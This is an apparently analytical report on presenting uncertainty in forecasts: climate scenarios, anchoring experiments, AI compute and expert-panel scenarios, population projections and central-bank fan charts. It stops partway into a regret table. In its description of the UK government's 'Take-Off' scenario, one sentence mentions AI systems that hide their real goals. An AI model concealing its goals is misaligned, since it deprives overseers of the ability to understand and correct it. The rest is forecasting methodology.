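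Critics and defenders can both claim some support from that decision. Chris Smith, one of the designers, says that RCP8.5 wasn't implausible in 2010 and became so because the world slowed the growth of emissions. If he is right, the scenario usefully described a danger that people then partly avoided, as Grübler and Nakicenovic would expect. Critics reply that the coal assumption was always doubtful. Nobody published a probability for emissions above RCP8.5 in 2011, so we can't check how likely its developers thought the danger was.

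### From journals to an executive order

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, 2025), which cites RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science by federal agencies. The order describes RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than the estimated recoverable reserves. Van Vuuren also considers the scenario unlikely, and Hausfather and Peters had warned against presenting it as the likely outcome. But even Roger Pielke Jr., a prominent critic of RCP8.5, wrote in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?* (2025) that the order's account of the scenario itself fell short of the "gold standard".

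The order also requires federal employees to be "transparent about the likelihood of the assumptions and scenarios used". They may rely on highly unlikely scenarios only where the law requires it or where these are otherwise relevant to a decision. The designers of the CMIP7 set have declined to say how likely each scenario is, so officials who use it will need to form some view of their own to comply, as Schneider in effect predicted users would have to.

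After the new set of scenarios appeared, Trump wrote in May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "wrong". McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither developed nor owned RCP8.5, and that a scenario is not a prediction. RCP8.5 also assumed no climate policy, whereas countries have adopted some. But these distinctions are hard to defend in public when scientists have called the scenario "business as usual". A published estimate that RCP8.5 had a few per cent chance of occurring would have been easier to point to.

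The same confusion has begun again with the new set. In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the CMIP7 scenarios as "forecasts" in a *New York Times* article. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that they are nothing of the kind, and accused the pair of bringing RCP8.5 back by another route. Hausfather had criticised others for the same kind of misreading in 2020. Pielke has also questioned whether the new High scenario is plausible, in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*

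### Which lessons apply to AI forecasts?

The RCP8.5 case suggests that disclaimers do little once a scenario circulates without its documentation. AI forecasters face the same problem because they publish for readers they don't know. MUFG, for example, called McKinsey's middle case a "baseline scenario" in its report.

Readers could also mistake the spread of published estimates for the spread of outcomes, as with RCP8.5's position at the 90th percentile of published scenarios. BloombergNEF's 2030 forecast for American data centres, for example, is typical of current estimates, but all of them could be too high.

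Old scenarios also stay in use after events have overtaken them. Researchers started work on the previous set of climate scenarios in 2015, and climate models finished running them only by 2020, when the first five projected years had already passed. Five years are a small part of a climate scenario that runs to 2100, but they would be the entire length of Epoch AI's projection.

The short horizon of AI forecasts also makes the IPCC's reasons for avoiding probabilities much less persuasive. AI forecasters can check a five-year band within their careers and correct the next one, while nobody publishing a climate scenario today will be able to compare it with emissions in 2100. Climate scenarios are also useful without probabilities because dozens of climate models take them as common inputs. Most AI bands have no such use, and readers see the chart itself as the result.

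AI forecasters also usually intend the middle band as a forecast. Forecasters who call a curve the median have made a judgement about likelihood, so they can't then claim that such judgements are impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected probabilities from hundreds of experts on questions harder than how large a cluster will be.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection still applies where the reader's decision could change the outcome. A legislator considering a pause in AI training needs to compare compute growth with and without one, and a forecast that includes a 10% chance of a pause would mix the two cases. A grid operator who has to order transformers years in advance has no control over whether there will be a pause, so the 10% belongs in the forecast it uses.

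## Do three bands anchor readers and policymakers?

People's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have just seen, and people who choose among three options often take the middle one. Both habits could give the central case of a forecast more influence than the evidence behind it deserves. It is much less certain that they do so in practice. One of the closest experiments tested students forecasting phone sales and had no middle case. Some readers have misread published AI scenarios, but nobody has measured how much a central curve changed the judgement of officials who saw it.

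### Anchoring and the middle option

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what they thought the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. This 20-point difference was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the two irrelevant numbers.

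McKinsey's $5.2 trillion forecast is relevant information, so a reader who had guessed $2 trillion and moved close to it may have learned something. The move is a mistake only if it goes further than the forecast's accuracy justifies, and nobody can tell that from the reader's final estimate. To find out, a researcher would have to randomly assign similar people to see different figures and compare their answers.

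Anchoring may also make ranges too narrow. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) describe one explanation for overconfidence, that people start from the most likely value and adjust too little when they set the limits around it. Having to produce a single-number forecast probably makes this worse. The same could happen to a forecaster who draws the central curve first, then looks for plausible curves on either side.

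In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky tested the appeal of a middle option by asking people to choose a camera. When people had only a cheap model and a more expensive one to choose from, half chose each. When the researchers added a third, much more expensive model, 57% chose the one now in the middle, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two, the share choosing the more expensive one rose from 50% to 72%.

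Forecasters choose their outer curves much as a shop chooses its range of cameras. If McKinsey had dropped its constrained case and added one above the accelerated case, the middle figure would have been $7.9 trillion instead of $5.2 trillion, with no new evidence about data centres. But readers of forecasts have a better reason than camera buyers to favour the middle, since forecasters usually put the likeliest outcome there. Readers make a mistake when they favour a curve because it is in the middle and ignore the reasons for it.

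### An experiment with optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Goodwin and colleagues tested whether showing people two extreme futures would make them less overconfident. They recruited 68 business students from a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. For each product, the students forecast demand in week 21, estimated the probability that actual demand would be within 5% of their forecast, and chose how many units to produce.

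The researchers used artificial data. Demand for every product varied at random around 125 units, with no trend, so the best forecast was always 125. The standard deviation was 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the other three.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a short optimistic text and a short pessimistic one about each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For a phone called Product K, the optimistic text mentioned good reviews and a favourable economy, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier of a key part.

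| | Students | Mean error of forecasts (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 | 643 |

Students who read scenarios made forecasts about 40% further from the true value. A standard forecasting program using the same 20 weeks of data had a mean error of 10.7. The scenarios did not make forecasts too high or too low on average, and the difference between mild and strong wording was too small to distinguish from chance.

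The errors came mainly from how students responded to the latest week. They treated a random rise or fall in the final observation as a lasting change, and students who had read scenarios did so more strongly. In the researchers' statistical model, each unit of difference between the last observation and the product's average moved the forecast by 1.06 units without scenarios and 1.52 units with them. Demand for Product K fell to 99 in the last week, about 23 below its average. The model implies a typical forecast of about 99 without scenarios, the same as the last value, and about 92 with them.

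Goodwin and colleagues think that students paid attention to the scenario that agreed with the latest movement and discounted the other. After a fall, for example, students would have found the supplier dispute more convincing than the good reviews. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers inferred it from the forecasts and did not observe which text each student relied on.

The scenarios also did not make students more cautious. The researchers used each stated probability to work out how much variation the student expected. For instance, someone who is 80% sure that demand will be within 5% of 140 is assuming a standard deviation of about 5.5 units. The implied standard deviation was roughly 5 to 6 units in every group, for both steady and erratic products. All but 6 of the 408 answers underestimated the true variation.

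Worse forecasts led to worse production plans. The factory could make 750 units, and an ideal plan would have had expected sales of 696. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and made every plan use the full capacity, the three groups no longer differed significantly. Yet students who had read the scenarios rated them useful for forecasting, with average scores above 4 out of 5. So when policymakers say a set of scenarios was helpful, that is poor evidence that it improved a decision.

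### How far the experiment applies to AI forecasts

The experiment did not test whether readers anchor on a central curve. Its scenarios were texts without numbers, and the researchers left out a middle scenario to draw attention to the extremes. The demand data were also pure noise by design, so the scenarios could not contain information that would improve a forecast. A scenario about chip factories or grid connections, by contrast, may tell readers something true that they did not know.

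The result suggests a risk for readers of AI forecasts. After a striking advance such as the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a reader might treat the aggressive curve as confirmed and stop considering the conservative one, then do the reverse after a disappointing model. Some of that movement would be justified, because a new AI result is real evidence about the trend, unlike a random dip in phone sales. We can't tell from the experiment how much.

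Earlier studies summarised by Goodwin and colleagues found similar effects on confidence. In 1987 Schnaars and Topol gave people an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario along with past data, and the participants became more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Önkal and two colleagues found in 2013 that scenarios also raised confidence when people gave their forecasts as prediction intervals.

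Other results are more favourable to showing several futures, though they are mixed. Researchers have tested scenarios as a way to reduce overconfidence in personal decisions, company strategy and forecasts of quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago. Some found that people who write their own scenarios consider them more plausible and become less overconfident. In another study, people predicting how long a task would take focused on the optimistic scenario and disregarded the pessimistic one. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the two scenarios to separate groups, so that neither group can ignore its scenario.

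These studies all concern business, personal or general forecasts. None tested whether officials have the same habits when they read compute curves, though that is a reasonable assumption. Officials may also discuss a forecast with colleagues who disagree, which the students in the experiment could not do.

### How LEAP's vote shares became probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in its first survey, in the summer of 2025. Each described what AI could do by the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people used it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years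 of research in days or weeks.

The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred, not how likely each scenario was. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about half for moderate. But when Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they reported these percentages as the probabilities that experts gave to each scenario. In its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

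*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) compares the mistake of treating a share of votes as a probability to misreading an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%.

The size of the error depends on how the panellist expects the panel to vote. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, a share *a* of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share *b* will choose "rapid" anyway. The share to expect is then

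*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

This equals *p* when everybody on the panel recognises rapid progress and nobody reports it by mistake. With less agreement, an answer of 23% can correspond to very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
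| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

Panellists may not have made this calculation. One said in the discussion under Bouchard's post that he had misread the question, and he thought this was decent evidence that the question was "too confusing to be useful". So the published averages probably mix answers to several different questions.

Nobody will officially announce in 2030 whether AI progress was slow or rapid, so the institute could never score a direct question. It chose its unusual wording because a panel vote gives it a result to score each forecaster against. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now give 23% as the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario.

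A later survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, instead asked economists and other groups for the probability that each scenario would be the one an expert panel chose most often. The answers are probabilities, but of the panel's vote rather than of the progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, which has the same title, again leaves out this condition. It reports that economists gave a 14% chance that AI progress will "most closely match" the rapid scenario, without mentioning the panel. The omission matters less here, because a panel's most common choice is more likely to be right than any single vote.

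A headline can also give a forecast date without the condition attached to it. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 80% among experts. The heading above the result gives the median year, 2050, but omits that the question asked for a year assuming that the panel does come to agree. If we allow for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which agreement is as likely as not moves to the late 2050s.

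### Did the slow scenario set the floor too high?

Bouchard also argues that the scenarios may have anchored the panel. Calling a very capable AI "slow progress", and offering nothing slower, could make respondents treat it as the minimum. The slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, whereas forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard would have had AI more or less stagnate in the lowest scenario.

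One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so a panellist who expected stagnation could still choose the slow one. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The author also pointed to a question in the same survey with a wider range of outcomes, in which panellists rate AI's eventual impact on a scale that includes technologies as modest as credit cards.

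The "best matching" wording gives pessimistic answers a place to go, but it does not prevent anchoring. A panellist who sees dishwashing robots described as slow progress may raise every other expectation too. A staff member of an organisation that funds the institute defended the question on other grounds, arguing that most respondents did not seem to find the slow scenario too fast because only 28% of the answers went to it. But if the wording had raised expectations, it would also have lowered that share. Every panellist answered the same version, so the results cannot show whether the wording had this effect.

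Other surveys show that wording can greatly change forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people by 2047 when the question was about "tasks", and by 2116 when it was about "occupations". The institute's 2023 work on human extinction found a median probability of 5% by 2100 when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes. Neither comparison used three scenarios, and the LEAP author notes that very small probabilities pose a special difficulty. Still, the extinction result is close to anchoring, since the examples showed respondents very small numbers.

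Karger and colleagues may have added another anchor, because their survey's instructions included LEAP's earlier averages of about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Their experts' median answers were 30%, 50% and 10%. The answers for slow and moderate progress are very close to the averages respondents had just read, but the answer for rapid progress is less than half the earlier average. Without a group that answered before seeing the averages, we can't tell whether they had any effect.

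A test would be fairly easy to run. When LEAP repeated the question in February 2026, the middle half of its 231 experts put the probability of the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the institute gave a random half of those experts an extra option in which progress stalls, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five or six points in the average forecast. The LEAP author has said the project is running framing tests and will publish them.

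Events since the survey have weakened the complaint that the slow scenario was far too fast. By November 2026 AI could complete well-defined software tasks that take a person about a week, and it had solved famous open problems in mathematics. But a slow scenario can influence the people who see it even if it turns out to be realistic, so other versions of the question are still worth testing.

### The three-band forecast and compute thresholds

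Epoch AI's projection of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is more directly relevant to policy decisions than most three-band forecasts. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Every model above 10²⁶ FLOP also exceeds that threshold, so the projected 61, 235 and 528 models by 2030 are minimum counts of the models a rule like the EU's would cover.

Epoch AI thanks an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for support and input throughout the project. This shows that the department was interested in the projection, but not that anyone there relied on the median band or changed a policy because of it.

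The main policy conclusion is the same whichever band a reader chooses. In all three, a fixed threshold that covered a handful of models in 2025 covers dozens or hundreds by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would need either more staff or a threshold that changes with the technology.

Budgets are more sensitive to the choice of band. The line under the report's title gives only the median forecast of 10 models above the threshold by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. The other two bands come later. An official who based staffing on that line would plan for nearly four times as many models as in the conservative band and fewer than half as many as in the aggressive one. Published estimates so far are below even the conservative band.

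A moving threshold would reduce a regulator's workload but increase the relative uncertainty in forecasting it. Under Epoch AI's bands, a rule covering only models with more than 10% of the compute of the largest training run would apply to 3, 11 or 56 models released in 2030. The highest number is about 19 times the lowest, compared with about 9 times for the fixed threshold. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers may not publish.

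The projection covers the number of models, not how dangerous they are. If algorithms become 1.8 to 5.3 times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2030 will be as capable as one trained with between 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2025 algorithms. A threshold that rose with the largest training run could therefore exempt models more capable than those it covered at the start. Epoch AI mentions this problem but leaves algorithmic progress out of the three bands, so people who start from the chart can easily overlook it.

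### Who uses the middle case?

MUFG's choice of McKinsey's $5.2 trillion as its baseline looks like the middle-option effect, but McKinsey had already favoured that case, and the bank also featured the accelerated case prominently. The news report on Berkeley Lab's forecast instead led with the outer bounds. We can't tell from either example whether the writers would have chosen other figures if the outer cases had been different.

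If a grid planner or regulator adopted a middle case, it would be hard to tell whether they were anchored or had good reasons to think it most likely. Regulators may also find it easier to approve spending based on a figure labelled "base" or "reference", so the choice could follow from the rules of the approval process.

A planner's choice is better evidence of anchoring when compared with the costs of building too much or too little. Suppose that each gigawatt of missing capacity costs three times as much as a gigawatt of unused capacity. The planner should add a gigawatt whenever there is more than a 25% chance that customers will need it, which means building up to the 75th percentile of demand. A planner who accepts these costs and a published distribution, but still builds for the median, is giving the middle figure too much weight. Nobody can do this calculation for cases like McKinsey's,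 which have no probabilities, so an outsider can't show that choosing the middle case was a mistake.

### Government scenarios with more than three futures

Two official sets of AI scenarios from 2026 do not use the three-curve format. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four trajectories, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, with two variations of each. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories, grouped under three rates of progress.

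| | Murphy and colleagues, LEAP | Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | Government Office for Science, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 3 | 4 | 5, in 3 groups |
| Slowest | AI is a capable assistant but rarely finds new solutions | AI stays near its 2025 level | AI beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Fastest | AI can surpass the best human workers | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
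| Probabilities | Expected vote shares | None | None |

Hobbs and colleagues describe four trajectories, so there is no single middle one. A reader who avoids the extremes still has to choose between slower and continued progress. "Progress continues" may still look like the default, because it extends the recent trend as a central case does. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress.

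The British scenarios include a middle group of two, in which AI progress continues at its current rate. The two differ mainly in their economic effects. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in "Transformation Economy" AI displaces large numbers of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. An official who settles on the middle rate of progress therefore still has to prepare for two very different labour markets, rather than for one, as with a single central curve.

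The fast group has only one scenario, "Take-Off", which combines the most capable AI with weak security, poor international cooperation and systems that hide their real goals. As with a stacked band, readers might conclude that very rapid progress must come with all of these. The Government Office for Science says that the future will mix elements of several scenarios and that better outcomes are possible with the right policies. It also left British government intervention out of every scenario so that departments could test their own policies against them.

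To build the original set in 2023, the office defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, such as capability and safety, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. Because the stories were selected for variety, the number of stories in a group doesn't indicate how likely that group is. Two of the five updated stories involve slower progress, but that doesn't mean slower progress has a 40% chance.

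The office treats likelihood as outside the scope of its work, but its key findings include several judgements about likelihood. It writes that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. Even the lowest capability score in its scenarios means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The British set therefore has no scenario in which AI stagnates, unlike the set from Hobbs and colleagues.

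The OECD's lower trajectories quickly became outdated because they use evidence only up to October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues expect that, if progress slows, AI in 2030 will complete well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. METR's results of November 2026 suggest that AI can already complete self-contained software tasks of that length at least half the time, though often not reliably enough to work unsupervised. An official who still treats the four trajectories as evenly spaced around the present would be using an outdated starting point.

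The British scenarios may have more influence because the office wants every department to use them as a "shared baseline". The office says departments had already used the earlier set to test policies, but it doesn't compare them with departments that planned without scenarios. A common baseline makes plans easier to compare, but it also means that any gap in the scenarios affects planning across the whole government. If nobody adds a stagnation scenario, for example, spending plans that depend on AI raising productivity may never be tested against one.

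## What other ways of reporting uncertainty are there?

Population agencies, central banks and survey researchers have tried several alternatives to three curves without probabilities. Each gives readers information that such curves leave out, but requires more data or more judgement from the forecaster.

### Full probability forecasts

In July 2014 the United Nations issued its first official probabilistic population projections, covering every country up to 2100. Its earlier projections did not formally state probabilities, according to *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015). The UN now simulates several thousand possible futures and uses their mean as its medium scenario, but its *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024) urges users to look at the prediction intervals as well. The 2024 projections were also the first to give probabilities for international migration, according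 to *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024).

Readers can now see how likely the UN thinks a given population is, but that probability still depends on the UN's model. *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, on the blog endtropy, compares the UN's projection for 2100 with the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's 2020 projection. The UN expects 10.2 billion people, with a 95% interval of 9.0 to 11.4 billion. The institute expected 8.8 billion, with an interval of 6.8 to 11.8 billion. The UN's projection therefore implies less than about a 2.5% chance of a population as low as the institute's central estimate.

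Lutz and Goldstein list the objections that statistical agencies have raised to probabilistic forecasts. A 95% interval can look more exact than the knowledge behind it, users may find a full distribution too complicated, and many agencies lack staff who can run the simulations. Lutz and Goldstein reply to the complexity objection that users ignore high and low variants because nobody can say what they stand for. They think people who care about uncertainty should use either full probabilities or scenarios that make no claim about likelihood. Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria had nevertheless published probabilistic forecasts by 2004.

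An agency can't get realistic probabilities just by drawing random values between its old high and low scenarios. Tuljapurkar and colleagues tried this for the American population from 1997 to 2096. They ran their smooth-path simulation on Social Security's fertility range of 1.6 to 2.2 children per woman, which they treated as a 95% range, and compared the results with those of a model fitted to American births and deaths since 1933. The average forecasts were similar, but the random scenarios gave much narrower intervals for the total population, births, and the number of elderly people per worker. Random draws could not correct the official fertility range, which was much narrower than the historical record implied.

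The distribution of outcomes from random scenarios also takes its shape from the probabilities the forecaster assigns to growth rates. When Tuljapurkar and colleagues made all final growth rates in a range equally likely, the population after 50 years was spread almost evenly across its range. In the fitted model, fast and slow years partly offset each other, so the logarithm of the population approaches a bell curve. An AI forecaster who spreads probability evenly between a conservative and an aggressive growth rate will get an even spread of compute on a logarithmic scale, whatever the evidence.

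A fitted model avoids this but needs a long record. Tuljapurkar and colleagues had more than 60 years of annual data, while the training compute data Epoch AI used for its projection starts in 2010.

### When three scenarios are enough

*Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Goldstein, 2004) shows that three carefully chosen scenarios can come close to a full probability forecast, which is the best defence of the three-band format. Goldstein compared scenarios for the female population of the United States from 1990 with simulations based on the fitted model of Lee and Tuljapurkar.

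Goldstein's main change was to set high and low fertility at the ends of the 95% interval for the long-run average, which is narrower than the interval for any single year. The resulting scenarios matched the 95% interval for total population almost exactly, partly because two errors offset each other. Combining high fertility with low mortality made the range for the total slightly too wide, while smooth paths without booms and busts made the range for each age group slightly too narrow.

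The range for a ratio needs a separate correction. Goldstein's example is the number of women aged 65 and over for each woman aged 20 to 64 in 2040:

1. His low, medium and high scenarios have 27.9, 32.2 and 36.5 million older women, and 64.2, 78.9 and 94.8 million of working age.
2. Dividing within each scenario gives ratios of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.39. The range is narrow because both groups are large in the same scenario.
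3. The number of older women depends on mortality, while the number of working age depends mostly on births after 1990. Goldstein therefore sets the correlation between them to zero.
4. If the low and high scenarios are four standard deviations apart, the standard deviations are about 7% of the medium value for older women and 10% for women of working age.
5. The standard deviation of the ratio is then √(0.07² + 0.10²), or about 12%, which gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.51. This is five times as wide as the range in step 2.

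The method works well for about 60 years. It assumes that fertility and mortality are independent, and it isn't suitable for narrow age groups or for totals over many years, such as the balance of a pension fund. The forecaster also needs to know how much the long-run average might vary. Goldstein took this from the fitted model, and he notes that anyone who already has such a model should usually run the full simulation. Other forecasters can ask experts about the long-run average or check how many outcomes fell within their past scenarios.

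AI forecasters could ask experts for the 10th and 90th percentiles of average growth in compute over the whole forecast period, then draw the outer curves at those rates. The chart would look the same, but readers would know what the curves meant.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Policymakers often want to know what will happen if something else happens first. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2003) answer such questions with probabilities in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*. They simulated the world's population 2,000 times, sorted the futures into three equal groups by average fertility from 2000 to 2050, and did the same by life expectancy. With medium life expectancy, the median population in 2050 was 7.7 billion in the low-fertility futures (80% interval 7.0 to 8.3 billion) and 10.0 billion in the high-fertility ones (9.0 to 10.9 billion).

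Epoch AI assigns no probabilities to its paths. Sanderson and colleagues, however, know how many of their simulated futures belong to each group, so they can combine the groups into one forecast with a median of 8.8 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses conditions for a subject with no comparable history. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It also asked about the losses from cybercrime that people would report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses by 2030:

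| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Readers who disagree with the panel about the speed of AI progress can still use these figures. Suppose a reader gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. The table has no column for moderate progress, but if its risk is between those for slow and rapid progress, the overall risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. The result is approximate because the figures are medians of many experts' answers.

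The table doesn't show how much of the difference rapid progress would cause. The experts expected higher losses for 2026 in the rapid scenario, although 2026 was almost half over and the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Faster progress after 2026 can't raise losses in 2026, but the experts may have reasoned that a world with rapid progress by 2030 would probably already be ahead in 2026. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the extra risk.

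Conditional forecasts can also help people decide whether to wait for more information. Sanderson and colleagues ask how a forecast for 2050 made in 2000 would change if they made it in 2010 instead. They sort the simulated futures by whether the population in 2010 is above or below its median, then compare the 2050 ranges of the two groups. If the ranges are nearly the same, a government will learn little about 2050 from ten more years of population data. If they are far apart, waiting may be worthwhile.

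### The Bank of England's fan charts

A fan chart has a central path surrounded by shaded bands, which widen with time and show the probability of outcomes further from that path. The Bank of England was known for publishing its inflation and growth forecasts as fan charts. The central path was the outcome it considered most likely, given assumptions about interest rates, government policy, exchange rates and energy prices.

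Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended abolishing the charts. The Bank had commissioned the review from Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, after large forecasting errors in the pandemic and the energy crisis. He wrote that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and that the public paid them little attention. He proposed replacing them with a section on uncertainty that could include the Bank's record of errors. He also wanted the Bank to publish selected scenarios next to the central forecast, which it would keep but emphasise less.

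The central path of a fan chart may rest on assumptions that the Bank of England itself doesn't believe, and the chart can hide this. In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's scheme to pay furloughed workers would end, although most people expected an extension. In August 2022 it projected high inflation and a long recession, on the assumption that the government would not help households with energy bills. If the Bank also publishes a scenario that includes the government's help, readers can more easily see that the central path depends on such an assumption.

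The Bank of England accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, as MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reported. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank went further than he had proposed and published a *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) with three scenarios and no central forecast.

In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets interest rates, explains how the Bank built its scenarios. He arranges them by two inputs, energy prices and "second-round effects", which are the further rises in wages and other prices that energy costs cause. The Bank published scenarios A, B and C, and Taylor also discusses two extra ones, T and M.

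| Energy prices | Weakest second-round effects | Central estimate | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the futures market | A | T | |
| Shock lasts longer | | B | M |
| Severe shock | | | C |

The Bank raised both inputs together from A to C, so readers can't tell how much each one matters. Forecasters do the same when they stack the inputs of a compute forecast. Taylor plotted all nine combinations and found that the energy shock accounted for most of the difference in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. He also suggests that a large shock may cause stronger second-round effects. If so, the two inputs are correlated and the Bank was right to move them together.

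B was the middle scenario, but Taylor places T, which uses the Bank's usual assumptions for a central forecast, between A and B. In C, energy prices are at about the 95th percentile implied by options markets. Someone who picked B would therefore have expected more inflation than the Bank's traditional method implied. Taylor mentions a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people may wrongly treat the middle of an odd number of scenarios as central. Taylor suggests varying the number of scenarios and giving readers guidance on probability.

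Taylor also defends the fan chart, arguing that the uncertainty remains when the Bank stops drawing it. Experiments by the Bank's staff and academic colleagues support his view. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed members of the public and experts the same kind of forecast as a fan chart, a dot plot, a box-and-whisker plot, a speedometer or a range. People understood the fan charts well, and fan charts were the best format for showing both the expected outcome and the uncertainty.

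In a second experiment, with 1,600 people in Britain, a single-number forecast initially held expectations in place slightly better than a fan chart. After the forecast turned out wrong, expectations drifted much less among people who had seen the fan chart. McMahon and colleagues also found that people consistently underestimated uncertainty and that fan charts helped correct this. They didn't compare fan charts with scenarios, so the results don't show that the Bank was wrong to prefer scenarios. The results do weaken Bernanke's argument that fan charts give readers little useful information.

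Deciding how wide the fan should be and whether it should lean to one side is harder. Millard (2026) examined the charts of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British forecasting institute, and found that they matched the spread of its past errors imperfectly. He still considers fans based on past errors useful and suggests adjusting their width with surveys of uncertainty, but he found no convincing way to set the lean.

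Past errors are also a poor guide when the economy is changing. In that situation, Modeling Unforeseeable Future's *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, a blog on economic forecasting, recommends scenarios over a single forecast with a fan chart. A compute forecaster who expects a trend break has a similar reason to present a scenario showing where the break would lead.

### Planning for several futures without probabilities

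Some decisions require a planned response to each possible future but not a probability for each. In April 2026 the Bank of England kept its interest rate at 3.75% and described which signs would change its policy. It would act more strongly against inflation if second-round effects looked stronger than expected, for instance because the energy shock grew or because households had become more alert to rising prices, and less strongly if those effects looked weaker. The Bank gave no probability for either case.

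A planner who has to commit money now can compare regrets. The regret of a plan is how much more it costs than the best plan would have cost in the same future. Suppose a power company thinks demand from data centres could be 6, 10 or 18 GW, and that each missing gigawatt costs three times as much as an unused one. The table measures regret in units of one unused gigawatt:

| Capacity built | Demand is 6 GW | Demand is 10 GW | Demand is 18 GW | Largest regret |
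|---|---|---|---|---|
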